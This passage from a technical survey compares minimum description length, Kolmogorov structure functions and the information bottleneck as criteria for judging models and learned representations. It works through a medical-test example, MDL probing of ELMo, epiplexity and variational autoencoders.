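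The formula that gives 156 leaves out constants that affect the threshold. Each probability in the four-cell model comes from only a quarter of the patients, so it needs less precision than ½ log₂ n implies. With the exact NML penalty for every cell, and a sample whose frequencies match the true probabilities, the threshold is about 100. Real samples also vary by chance, and the model with more parameters can fit more of that variation. Averaged over random samples of up to 50 patients, the two models' exact totals are within about half a bit of each other, so neither model is strongly favored. Far above the threshold, the constants don't affect which model is chosen.

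The candidates can include all 15 ways to group four readings, not just these two. A uniform code for the choice adds the same log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits to each grouping's description length, so it does not change how they rank.

Rissanen interpreted the two parts of the total as structure and noise. For 1,000 patients and four cells, about 20 bits describe structure and 675 describe noise. What counts as noise depends on the model. If a second test predicted the illness better, a model that used it could count some of the 675 bits as structure.

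### Kolmogorov complexity and Bayesian model choice

MDL is a restricted version of Kolmogorov complexity, an older and more general idea. The Kolmogorov complexity of a data set is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data and then stops. This measure covers every regularity that a program can express, and the choice of programming language changes it by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. Rissanen took inspiration from Kolmogorov's 1965 paper on the subject.

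Kolmogorov complexity cannot be used directly because no program can compute it for every data set, and for a sample of a few hundred bits, the constant that depends on the programming language can be larger than the differences of interest. MDL therefore replaces the programming language with a narrower set of descriptions, such as those based on coins or polynomials, in which the shortest can be found. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) presents this approach as a formal version of Occam's razor designed for practical use. However, MDL misses regularities that the chosen descriptions cannot express. For example, a short program can print the binary digits of π, but a code based on coins would need about one bit per digit.

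The link with Bayesian statistics is closer. Hurwitz and colleagues note that if each hypothesis has prior probability 2^(−L(H)), the one that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H) is also the most probable given the data. Comparing two models by their mixture codes is the same as computing a Bayes factor, the standard Bayesian measure of how strongly data favour one model over another. The formula −log₂ P(D|θ̂) + (k/2) log₂ n is also the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz derived in 1978, the year of Rissanen's first paper.

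Grünwald nevertheless rejects the common claim that MDL is a special case of Bayesian inference. NML is not a mixture over a prior, and neither are most prequential codes. The weights also have a different meaning. A Bayesian who gives a model a high prior probability believes that it is likely to be true, or at least that it will predict best, whereas the weights in MDL only determine which data will get a short code. Grünwald and Roos call them a luckiness function, because the user is lucky if the data are of that kind. An MDL user can therefore favour a small model because it may soon give useful predictions, while being almost certain that a larger one will eventually predict better.

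The minimum message length principle, which Wallace and Boulton introduced in 1968, is closer to the Bayesian view than MDL is. It always uses two-part codes and minimizes their expected length under a subjective prior, whereas refined MDL minimizes worst-case regret.

### Is the code for the model arbitrary?

Critics object that the length of a description depends on the language used. Two people could agree in advance that the one-bit codeword "0" stands for the four-cell model with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. With that code, this complicated model would give a shorter total description than the two-cell model after only a few patients.

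The code for models must be chosen before seeing the data. If it can change with the sample size, the protection against overfitting can disappear. Grünwald gives an example with Markov chains, models in which each symbol's probability depends on a fixed number of earlier symbols. If the code reserves its short codewords for chains just long enough to memorize n symbols, two-part MDL always selects the chain that reproduces the data exactly. If the code stays fixed, two-part MDL eventually finds the true chain under almost any code. The amount of data needed depends on the code, so this result guarantees little for a small sample.

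In refined MDL, NML completely determines the code length for a finite number of model families with finite parametric complexity. The code length also does not depend on how the parameters are expressed, so using the odds of illness instead of its probability would not change it.

Outside that case, the user still has to make some choices. Parametric complexity is infinite for many common families, including normal distributions with an unknown mean, because infinitely many means are possible. The user must then favour some region, for example by first encoding a bound on the mean or by setting aside the first few observations to determine the weights. With infinitely many models, no uniform code exists, so some models must get longer codewords than others. The user also decides which families to compare, and the shortest description is always relative to that list. Grünwald replies that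 every method that selects models and parameters together has this last problem, which is a fair defence of MDL against its rivals.

### Why prefer simple models of a complex world?

Another criticism is that Occam's razor is false, because the processes behind real data are often complicated. Grünwald answers that MDL is a strategy for learning from limited data, not a claim that simple models are more likely to be true. Suppose the data follow y = eˣ plus noise, and the candidates are polynomials, none of which is correct. MDL selects a low degree for a small sample and higher degrees as data accumulate, and with high probability the selected curve approaches eˣ.

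The medical example only partly supports this answer. The four-cell model is true, but with 100 labels the ½ log₂ n rule still selects the two-cell model. For predicting the next patient, the four-cell model becomes better at about 30 labels, when the error from estimating two more probabilities, about 1.44/n bits, falls below 0.0468. MDL takes longer to select the four-cell model because it adds up the losses from the beginning, including those on the early labels, which that model predicted badly. Grünwald and Roos describe a universal code that addresses this, the switch distribution, which can switch from one model to another partway through the data.

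### When every candidate is wrong

The most serious problem arises when no distribution in the family is the true one. MDL can then fail to select the best available model, even though code lengths still have a meaning without a true model, as Rissanen wanted. Grünwald and Langford constructed classification problems with infinitely many candidate models. All the models were wrong, but one was clearly the best because it was closest to the truth in KL divergence and gave the best predictions. MDL selected a worse model at every large sample size, and Bayesian inference failed in the same way.

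This happens because the limit on lucky compression described earlier applies only to comparisons with the true distribution. If that distribution is among the candidates, a rival chosen in advance is unlikely to give a much shorter code. If all the candidates are wrong, the limit doesn't cover the best of them. Suppose that a coin is fair and the only candidates are θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8. They are equally good, yet in 100 tosses the 0.8 coin has about a 14% chance of giving a code more than 20 bits shorter than the 0.2 coin's, a lead that would normally count as overwhelming evidence.

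The original examples were artificial, but later work found the same behaviour in more ordinary settings. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) produced it in linear regression. They also showed that with a finite number of models, MDL eventually finds the best one but can select very poor ones at fairly large sample sizes before that. De Heide (2016) found the problem on some real data sets.

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair raises every likelihood to a power η, usually below 1, so each observation counts for less and a lucky run produces a smaller lead. With η = 0.5, the 20-bit lead in the coin example would shrink to 10 bits. If η is small enough, a version of the guarantee holds again. Standard MDL cannot learn η from the data, so they provide a separate algorithm to choose it. They developed the method for Bayesian mixture codes, and Grünwald and Roos expect it to work for MDL methods in general.

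## How can a description length judge a representation?

MDL ranks models of a data set. A representation T is the output of an encoder, so MDL does not apply to it directly, and we first have to decide what role T plays in the message. The sender can transmit T to help the receiver reconstruct the input, or the receiver can already have T and need only the labels. T can also be the model in a two-part code, in which case its length measures how much structure the data contain.

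### Sending the input through a hidden code

An autoencoder is a neural network that turns an input into a code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Hinton and Zemel, in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, treated the code as part of a message. The sender transmits the code and then the reconstruction errors, so the receiver recovers the input exactly. The sender must also transmit the weights of the reconstructing half of the network, but only once. Hinton and Zemel ignore this model cost, on the assumption that there is enough data to make it negligible. Sending an input x with the code symbol t then costs

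E(t) = −log₂ π(t) + bits for the reconstruction errors

where π(t) is the probability that sender and receiver have agreed to give the symbol t.

Sometimes two symbols are equally good for an input, say at 5 bits each. In the bits-back argument, the sender uses the choice between them to save a bit. Suppose she also has an unrelated file to send, which looks like a string of random bits. She uses the next bit of the file to choose between the two symbols. Once the receiver has reconstructed the input, he can work out that the two symbols were equally good, and he can recover the bit of the file from the one he received. Since one of the 5 bits carried part of the file, the input itself takes only 4 bits.

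To recover the file, the receiver needs the encoder's probabilities, which the sender has not transmitted. In Hinton and Zemel's scheme, the receiver waits until all the inputs have arrived, then runs the same learning algorithm as the sender to get the same encoder.

Random choice can also pay when the symbols are not equally good. The net cost is the average cost of the symbols minus the entropy of the choice:

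F = Σ p(t|x) E(t) − H(T|x)

For two symbols that cost 5 and 6 bits, the possibilities include these:

| Chance of using the 5-bit symbol | Average bits sent | Bits refunded | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 2/3 | 5.333 | 0.918 | 4.415 |

The last row shows the optimal distribution, where each symbol's probability is proportional to 2^(−E(t)). Any other distribution lengthens the description by its KL divergence from the optimum, which is 0.085 bits for the fair coin. The optimal distribution often takes too much computation to find, but a network can use a simpler one and still get a valid upper bound on the description length, which training can then reduce.

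Hinton and Zemel tried this on 200 small images of smooth curves, each drawn through five points at random heights. Their network had four groups of six units and described an image by choosing one unit from each group. On new images it needed about 7 bits for the code and 18 for the errors. A network with the same 24 units in a single group needed 4 bits for the code but 36 for the errors. In the network with the shorter descriptions, each group had learned the height of one segment of the curve, so the code reflected how the images were made.

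That result depends on the limits of the decoder, as the medical example shows. After the refund, the code takes I(X;T) bits on average, provided that π(t) matches how often each symbol occurs. A perfect decoder, which uses the true p(x|t), then needs H(X|T) bits for the rest. The total is always H(X), which is 2 bits for the test reading, whether T is the grouping {1,2} and {3,4}, the useless grouping {1,4} and {2,3}, or a full copy. For the curve images, one code gave a clearly shorter total because the decoder could only add up the contributions of the chosen units and treat the errors as Gaussian noise. The total also doesn't depend on the target Y, so the code with the shortest total may still be poor for predicting the illness.

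### Sending the labels to someone who has the representation

One can bring in the target by giving the receiver the representation of every example and counting the bits needed to send the labels. Researchers already tested representations in a similar way, with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the activations of a network whose weights stay fixed. The usual score is the probe's accuracy on new examples.

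A probe can reach high accuracy by learning the task itself, even if the representation doesn't make the property easy to find. Hewitt and Liang demonstrated this with control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which it kept in every sentence. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized which word has which tag.

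Voita and Titov (2020) replaced accuracy with the length of a prequential code in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They sent the first 0.1% of the labels with a uniform code and trained a probe on them. They used this probe to encode the labels up to 0.2%, trained again on everything sent so far, and continued in growing blocks until all the labels were sent. They tested ELMo, a language model from 2018, on about 950,000 words of text. ELMo's layer 0 represents each word without its context, while layers 1 and 2 take the sentence into account.

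| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, probably because a word like "run" can be a noun or a verb, and layer 0 has no context to distinguish them, whereas the word's random tag never changes. The code is still shorter for the real tags, because the probe needs many examples to memorize an arbitrary table of random tags and so encodes the early labels inefficiently. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison at layer 0 with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

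They also used a two-part code that sends the probe's weights explicitly. The code treats each weight as uncertain, so by the bits-back argument, weights that need little precision take fewer bits to send. The results were similar, with 163 kilobits for the real tags at layer 0 and 267 for the random ones. This method also removes unnecessary units during training. At layer 0, the probe for the real tags kept 33 of 1,000 units in its first hidden layer and 49 of 1,000 in its second, while the probe for the random tags kept 214 and 137. The real tags, which took few examples to learn, could thus also be predicted with a small probe.

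Another test compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above layer 0. On a larger set of part-of-speech labels, layer 1 of the trained model gave 97.8% accuracy and a description length of 192 kilobits, while layer 1 of the random model gave 95.7% and 294 kilobits. Accuracy is less misleading here than it looks, because the random model's error rate is nearly double the trained model's, at 4.3% compared with 2.2%.

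### A ranking that changes with the number of labels

Code length also has a weakness, which is that the representation it favors can depend on the size of the sample used for the test. In the medical example, the coarse code gives the shorter message for 100 labels, but the full reading gives the shorter one for 1,000, even though neither representation has changed.

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) uses a curve to describe the problem. The curve plots a probe's loss on new data against the number of labels it has learned from. Validation loss is the height of the curve at one point, the prequential code length is the area under it up to that point, and mutual information corresponds to its height with unlimited data. Curves for different representations can cross, as in the paper's constructed example, where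 the label is the parity of certain bits of a long binary input. One representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, so it is useful immediately, but more labels don't improve the predictions. The other is the raw input, which is useless until the probe has enough examples to solve for the relevant bits and predict perfectly.

Their remedy is to fix a tolerance ε, a loss low enough to count as solving the task, and add up only the loss above it:

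SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

Here L(i) is the expected loss on new data after learning from i labels, and SDL stands for surplus description length. Once the loss reaches ε, further labels add nothing to the total, so it no longer depends on the size of the test set. If the loss never gets that low, the method gives a lower bound instead of a score.

Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of handwritten digits: one from a network trained on photographs of objects, the raw pixels, and the code of an autoencoder trained on the digits. The table gives code lengths in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) and SDL for a tolerance of 0.1.

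| Representation | Code length, 60 labels | Code length, 31,936 labels | SDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on photographs | 123 | 2,165 | 261 |
| Raw pixels | 147 | 5,002 | 1,837 |
| Autoencoder | 94 | 4,898 | more than 1,705 |

With 60 labels, the autoencoder has the shortest code, although none of the three yet supports good predictions. With all the labels, the network trained on photographs has by far the shortest code. The same reversal occurred with ELMo, where layer 0 had the shortest code for 461 labels and the longest for 474,838.

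We now have to choose a tolerance instead of a sample size, and this choice can also change the ranking. In the medical example, reaching a loss of 0.8 bits takes about 18 labels with the coarse code and 23 with the full reading. Reaching 0.75 bits takes about 51 with the coarse code and 39 with the full reading, and the coarse code never reaches a loss below 0.722 bits. But a tolerance is easier to justify than a sample size, because it can be based on what the predictor is for. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as ε. The result still depends on the kind of probe and how it learns.

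The original form of SDL sets ε to the lowest achievable loss, which is usually unknown. Donoway and colleagues replace it with the trained model's test loss and call the result excess description length. It is never larger than the original SDL, and one can compute it from an ordinary training run. If every example gets a fresh random label, excess description length is close to zero, because the model learns nothing that helps with new examples. With Hewitt and Liang's random tags, however, each word keeps its tag, so what the probe memorizes also works on new sentences.

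### Structure and noise in a single string

Probing needs a target. In 1974, Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate structure from noise in data without one. In his version, the data are a single string x and a model is any finite set S that contains x. A two-part code first describes the set, which takes K(S) bits, the length of the shortest program that lists its members. It then gives the position of x in the list, which takes log₂|S| bits. The structure function is the smallest second part that is possible when the first has at most α bits:

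h(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α }

For example, let x be the outcomes of 1,000 patients with low readings, of whom 800 are ill, in an order without any pattern. Suppose that 80 of the first 100 are ill. Leaving out small constants, the trade-off looks like this:

| Set | Bits for the set | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences of 1,000 outcomes | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
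| Those with exactly 800 ill | 10 | 717 | 727 |
| Those that also match the first 100 outcomes | 82 | 645 | 727 |
| Only x itself | 727 | 0 | 727 |

The first 10 bits of the model shorten the rest of the description by 283 bits. Each further bit shortens it by only one, so the total stays at K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x. A set that reaches this total is an algorithmic sufficient statistic, and the simplest such set is the minimal one. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi interpret the minimal set's description as the meaningful information in x and the remaining bits as noise. A simpler set misses some of the structure, and a more complex one treats noise as structure. The set that contains only x is sufficient but not minimal, as *Algorithmic information theory* notes, and the same is true of the copying encoder T = X.

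The set can also serve as a representation of the data. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of sending a picture of rain over a narrow channel. The sender says only that the picture shows rain, and the receiver fills in the drops at random. The new picture differs from the original in every drop but serves the same purpose.

Their main theorem is that, among all sets up to a given complexity, the set with the shortest two-part code also fits x best, up to terms that grow with the logarithm of the length of x. A set fits well if x is a typical member, with no simple property that singles it out. The theorem holds for every string and does not assume that any model is true. This doesn't contradict the failures of MDL with wrong models in the previous section, because those concerned predictions of new data, while the theorem is only about how well a model describes the data at hand.

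A string's sophistication is the number of bits in its minimal sufficient statistic. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) describes it as the information needed to grasp all of the string's regularities. Sophistication is 10 bits for the patients and close to zero for a constant string or fair coin tosses. No program can compute the structure function. One can find ever shorter descriptions but never be sure of having found the shortest. Mathematicians have proved that highly sophisticated strings exist, but nobody can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds some fixed limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) puts this limit at no more than a few thousand bits for typical programming languages, far below the amount of information in a large neural network.

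### Structure for an observer with limited computation

Finzi and colleagues also object that sophistication allows programs to run for any length of time. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. With unlimited time, one can find the seed and describe the string in a few hundred bits. To anyone with a realistic computer, the string is noise. They therefore consider only programs P that run within a time limit T (here a number of steps, not a representation). Among these they take the one that minimizes the two-part code for a random data set X:

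P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

The length of this program, |P*|, is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"). The other term, the time-bounded entropy, measures how much still looks random to an observer with that much time. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost the largest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, as one would want.

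Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity from neural networks. The simpler estimate is the prequential regret, which is the code length of the training data under the model as it trains, minus their code length under the final model. On a plot of the training loss, this is the area between the curve and its final level. The area is small both for data that a network learns immediately and for data that it cannot learn at all. The estimate is not rigorous, because the difference between two upper bounds is not necessarily a bound, and because a program of that length might not run within the time limit.

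The more careful estimate, requential coding, trains a "student" network on samples from a "teacher" network. Any typical sample from the teacher will do, so the sender doesn't have to encode the details of a particular one. The sender needs only about as many bits as the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions. According to *Requential Coding* (2026), evaluating this code length takes about 2.33 times the arithmetic of ordinary training. In Finzi and colleagues' tests, the prequential estimates were usually several times larger than the requential ones, but the two methods mostly ranked data sets in the same order.

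Finzi and colleagues' main demonstration uses elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets every cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. They trained language models to take the random starting state of a 64-cell row and predict its state 48 steps later.

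| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls almost at once | Low | Low |
| 30 | Does not fall | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Falls slowly throughout | Medium | High |

Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide in regular ways. A model without enough computation to simulate all 48 steps can learn these patterns instead, and describing them takes far more than 8 bits. In another experiment with this rule, some models could write out the intermediate rows. Above a certain amount of computation, they did better than models that predicted the last row directly. Their measured epiplexity also dropped abruptly, probably because they had learned the short rule itself. The amount of structure therefore depends on the observer as well as on the data.

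Finzi and colleagues also compared different types of natural data, using the same computing budget for each. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, such as the exact values of pixels.

Surplus description length and epiplexity both measure an area under a loss curve. Whitney and colleagues look for a small surplus description length, because a good representation leaves little for the probe to learn. But Finzi and colleagues look for a large epiplexity, because it means the network has learned a lot of structure from its training data and might reuse it for other tasks.

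Finzi and colleagues state that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful elsewhere. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) constructs two representations with the same score on an approximation to epiplexity, one of which allows perfect classification while the other allows only guessing. The chess data offer some evidence that such structure can be reused. When each game's final position came before its moves, the data were harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. Models trained on this order later solved puzzles about as well as models trained on the usual order, and were clearly better at judging how far ahead a player was.

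Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested the idea more directly. They trained a separate language model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven other tasks. With only five points, this is weak evidence (p = 0.05). They then chose training data to raise epiplexity. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this data averaged 43.3% on ten tasks, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier selection method and 42.2% without selection. For a model about a tenth of that size, the lead over the earlier method was only 0.1 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

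## Where do the two principles agree and where do they conflict?

The information bottleneck and MDL both weigh the cost of extra detail against its benefit, in bits. They differ in most other respects.

| | Information bottleneck | Minimum description length |
|---|---|---|
| What the code describes | Each input X, by a symbol T | A whole data set, together with the model |
| What the user starts from | A known joint distribution of X and Y | A sample |
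| Loss | Allowed, both about X and about Y | None, since the receiver recovers the data exactly |
| What sets the balance | β, which the user chooses | The number of observations and the code for models |
| What counts as noise | Detail in X that says too little about Y | Whatever the available models cannot compress |

The last row matters most when the MDL message includes the inputs. Suppose the clinic in the medical example used up its red paper before starting on the blue. Sending the colours for 1,000 patients takes 1,000 bits without a model but only about 10 if the sender states where the colour changed. That change is structure under MDL, but the bottleneck discards it because it is unrelated to the illness. If the sender transmits only the outcomes, the two principles agree, because separate probabilities for red and blue paper would add parameters to the MDL message without improving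 the predictions.

### β or the number of labels?

With hard codes, the bottleneck switches from grouping the readings as {1,2} and {3,4} to keeping all four separate when β passes about 21. The number of patients doesn't affect this, so at β = 10 it keeps two groups whether there are a hundred patients or a billion. MDL has no β and makes the same switch when the number of labels reaches about 156.

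The two conditions look alike when written out:

bottleneck: 0.0468 β > 1

MDL: 0.0468 n > log₂ n

For this decision, MDL therefore acts like a bottleneck with β = n/log₂ n, which is about 15 for 100 labels and about 100 for 1,000 labels. This conversion doesn't hold in general. If readings 1 and 4 were rare, the bottleneck would need much less than one bit per patient to separate them from their neighbours, but MDL would still have to describe two more probabilities.

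The better behaviour depends on the purpose. A test kit with only two indicator colours needs a coarse code, no matter how many patients its makers have studied. A researcher who wants to know whether the four readings really differ needs a rule that accounts for sample size.

Still and Bialek, in *How many clusters?*, added such a rule to the bottleneck. In a finite sample, every grouping looks more informative than it is, because it also fits chance variation. For hard groups, the average excess is approximately

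(K − 1)(C − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where K is the number of target values, C the number of groups and N the number of observations. They subtract a correction of this kind and pick the number of groups with the most information left. In one test, they simulated 50 objects of five kinds. The method found all five kinds with 200 or more observations per object, but only four with 100.

In the medical example, going from two groups to four raises the correction by 1.44/N bits. If the sample frequencies match the true probabilities, four groups score better than two from about 31 labels, far fewer than the 156 that MDL requires. Over the whole sample, the correction is a constant 0.72 bits per extra group, whereas MDL's penalty per parameter grows as ½ log₂ n. The correction gives the largest number of groups the data can support, but a user who wants a shorter code can choose fewer.

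### One loss function, two interpretations

The two principles meet in the variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder with a random encoder. Its training loss is the sum of a rate and a distortion:

rate = average of D(p(t|x)‖π(t))

distortion = average of −log₂ q(x|t)

Here π(t) is a distribution over codes that doesn't depend on the input, and q(x|t) is the decoder's probability for the input. The sum is the net length of a message under bits-back coding. Training a VAE therefore minimizes a code length, as *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (2019) points out.

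*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) treats the same loss as a rate-distortion trade-off. The rate is an upper bound on I(X;T), and H(X) minus the distortion is a lower bound. Weighting the distortion by β gives a bottleneck whose target is the input itself. The loss is a bits-back code length only when β = 1, and even then it leaves out the cost of describing the decoder, which full MDL would include.

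With sufficiently flexible networks, many different codes give the same total description length at β = 1, including codes that carry no information about the data. Alemi and colleagues demonstrated this with data from two hidden groups, which made up 70% and 30% of the cases. An observation carried 0.72 bits of information about its group. A VAE reproduced the distribution of the data perfectly, but its code had a rate of only 0.0003 bits. When they trained the same networks to reach a rate of 0.72 bits, the code recovered the two groups. Minimizing description length can therefore miss a useful representation. The experiment doesn't show how to find one in general, because they chose the target rate using their knowledge of how the data were generated.

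The two interpretations also differ when the receiver doesn't need an exact copy of the input. *Video Compression With Rate-Distortion Autoencoders* (2019) notes that bits-back coding works only for lossless compression, because the receiver needs the exact input to recover the sender's random choices. In lossy compression, the bits used for those choices can't be subtracted from the message length, so the sender needs the full −log₂ π(t) bits for each code t.

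### Sufficient statistics and causal states

Both principles have a version of the minimal sufficient statistic. The bottleneck approaches the ordinary one as β grows, and Kolmogorov's two-part codes lead to the algorithmic one. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that if a rule assigns each string a set containing it, and that set is always an algorithmic sufficient statistic, then the rule is also nearly sufficient in the ordinary sense. For any family of distributions of bounded complexity, the condition for ordinary sufficiency holds on average to within a constant number of bits, however long the string is.

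The reverse doesn't hold for every string. If patients are modelled as flips of a biased coin, the number of ill patients is always sufficient for the bias. But if the first 800 patients were ill and the other 200 healthy, a short program could print the whole sequence, and the 717 bits that pick it out from all the sequences with 800 ill patients would no longer be noise. The ordinary theory averages over every sequence the coin can produce, and gives one this orderly almost no weight.

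Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, connected the bottleneck to causal states, a concept from computational mechanics, which is a theory of how processes store and use information. Two histories of a process belong to the same causal state if they give the same forecast for its future. If an output depends only on the current input, two inputs share a state exactly when they have the same p(y|x). The bottleneck reaches this grouping as β goes to infinity. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had proposed the same grouping in his work on causal explanation.

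In the medical example, each reading is its own causal state. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the entropy of the causal states, here 2 bits, the statistical complexity. The coarse code would halve this entropy but lose some predictive information, whereas causal states keep all of it. Shalizi and Crutchfield describe β and the linear trade-off as ad hoc choices. They recommend the bottleneck for lossy compression and causal states for representing the structure of a natural process.

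Statistical complexity counts the bits needed to specify which state an input is in. Like the bottleneck, it leaves out the bits needed to specify which inputs belong to which state.

### Random labels for 4,096 inputs

This omission causes the sharpest conflict with MDL. Suppose there are 4,096 equally likely inputs, each a string of twelve binary digits, with half labeled 1 and half labeled 0. The labels could follow a simple rule, such as copying the first digit, or be random.

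The bottleneck cannot distinguish these cases. In both, the best code for any β above 1 is the label itself, with I(X;T) = I(T;Y) = 1 bit. Shuffling the inputs changes neither quantity.

There are 4096!/(2048!)², or about 2^4,090, balanced labellings, so naming a random one takes about 4,090 bits. Only 24 of them copy or invert a single digit, and naming one of those takes 4.6 bits. The choice of code matters little for this contrast because, by Kraft's inequality, in any code at most one balanced labelling in a thousand can have a codeword shorter than 4,080 bits.

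How MDL classifies the 4,090 bits depends on the sample. If each input appears once, a table of random labels is about as long as the labels it replaces. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (Achille, Paolini and colleagues, 2019) shows that, in this case, memorizing all the labels and guessing at even odds give equally short descriptions, up to a constant. Only the guessing model is minimal, so the data contain no structure. The paper describes random labels as a trivial task for learning, although they are hard to memorize.

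If the inputs recur with the same labels, including the table eventually shortens the total description. With 100,000 labels, the table adds only 0.04 bits per label, and this figure approaches zero as the sample grows. The bottleneck assumes that the distribution is known, as it would be in that limit. The two principles therefore conflict over learning from limited data. A learner that has seen 85% of the inputs can use the first-digit rule to label the other 614, but if the labels are random, it can only guess.

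Measurements on networks can have the same problem. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) estimates how much information a network's division of its inputs into cells gives about their true labels. With three layers of 25 units, the estimate was 2.54 bits out of a possible 2.64. After training on shuffled labels, it was still 2.43 bits, although the network predicted only 15.9% of the true test labels. The cells were so small that most test inputs were alone in their cells, and such a division appears to identify any set of labels.

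### Does noise solve the problem?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, acknowledged that mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one. They proposed adding a little noise to the inputs, so that labels become less certain near the boundary between the two classes. Their experiments used 4,096 inputs and a smooth function that turned the distance from a threshold into a probability. With this noise, I(X;Y) was still about 0.99 bits.

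To see the effect of noise, suppose that each of the twelve digits flips with probability 0.1 before the rule assigns the label, while the encoder still sees the original input.

| Labelling | Bits to name it | I(X;Y) without noise | I(X;Y) with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | About 5 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Random | About 4,090 | 1 | About 0.07 |
| Whether the number of 1s is odd | About 5 | 1 | 0.003 |

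Noise does separate the first two labellings, because the first digit usually survives, while a random label tends to change whenever any digit does. The third labelling shows that robustness to noise and description length are different properties. It is as easy to describe as the first, yet noise destroys even more of its information than it does for random labels, because flipping any one digit changes the label. Using noise to compare labellings favours those that give similar inputs the same label. This may be sensible for photographs or sounds, but the preference comes from the user's decision about which inputs are similar.

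Once the noise has produced the probabilities p(y|x), shuffling the inputs still doesn't change what the bottleneck can achieve. Wu and colleagues proved that any invertible change of the input preserves the range of β at which the bottleneck learns anything, even when the labels are noisy. Shuffling finitely many inputs is one such change. It also preserves the whole information curve, which depends only on how often each forecast p(y|x) occurs.

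An extension of the medical example shows this. The first two digits now encode the reading, so that a quarter of the 4,096 inputs have each of the forecasts 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The labels are noisy, and least certain near the boundary. Describing the assignment of forecasts to inputs takes about 11 bits, enough to name the two digits that matter and the forecast for each of their values. Shuffling the forecasts among the inputs at random leaves the information curve unchanged, but describing the assignment then takes about 8,170 bits. If the four probabilities are already known, the description saves 0.325 bits per label in either case. The total saving equals the length of the description after about 33 labels in the orderly case and 25,000 in the shuffled one.

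A more direct remedy is to count the model. Achille and colleagues combine MDL's model cost with an adjustable weight like the bottleneck's. With the weight on the data term, as elsewhere in this comparison, they minimize

K(p) + β L(p)

where K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the predictor p and L(p) is the number of bits it needs for the labels. At β = 1 this is an ordinary two-part code. If each of the 4,096 inputs appears once, the first-digit rule becomes worthwhile at a β of about 0.001, since some 5 bits of model save 4,096 bits of labels. For random labels, no predictor beats guessing until β reaches 1.

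Achille and colleagues replace K(p), which can't be computed in general, with a measure for neural networks: the KL divergence between a distribution over the weights after training and a distribution fixed before training. Others have kept the bottleneck and added a term for how much the encoder depends on its training data. Yang and colleagues bound this term by the code length of the network's parameters.

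## Do the layers of a deep network fit first and compress later?

Each layer of a deep network turns the input into a new set of activations, so one can judge every layer by I(X;T) and I(T;Y). Ordinary training rewards good predictions and does not penalize I(X;T). If trained networks still discarded irrelevant detail about the input, the information bottleneck would explain behavior that nobody had designed into them. A 2017 experiment seemed to show this happening during a long second stage of training. The dispute that followed was largely about how to measure I(X;T).

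### A chain of summaries

The idea came from Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so the layers T₁, T₂ and so on form a chain. Applying the data processing inequality at every step gives

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

No later layer can recover information about the target Y that an earlier one has lost. Tishby and Zaslavsky therefore proposed that each layer should keep as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about the layer below. The layers would then be increasingly coarse approximations to a minimal sufficient statistic, and moving up through them would resemble lowering β in steps.

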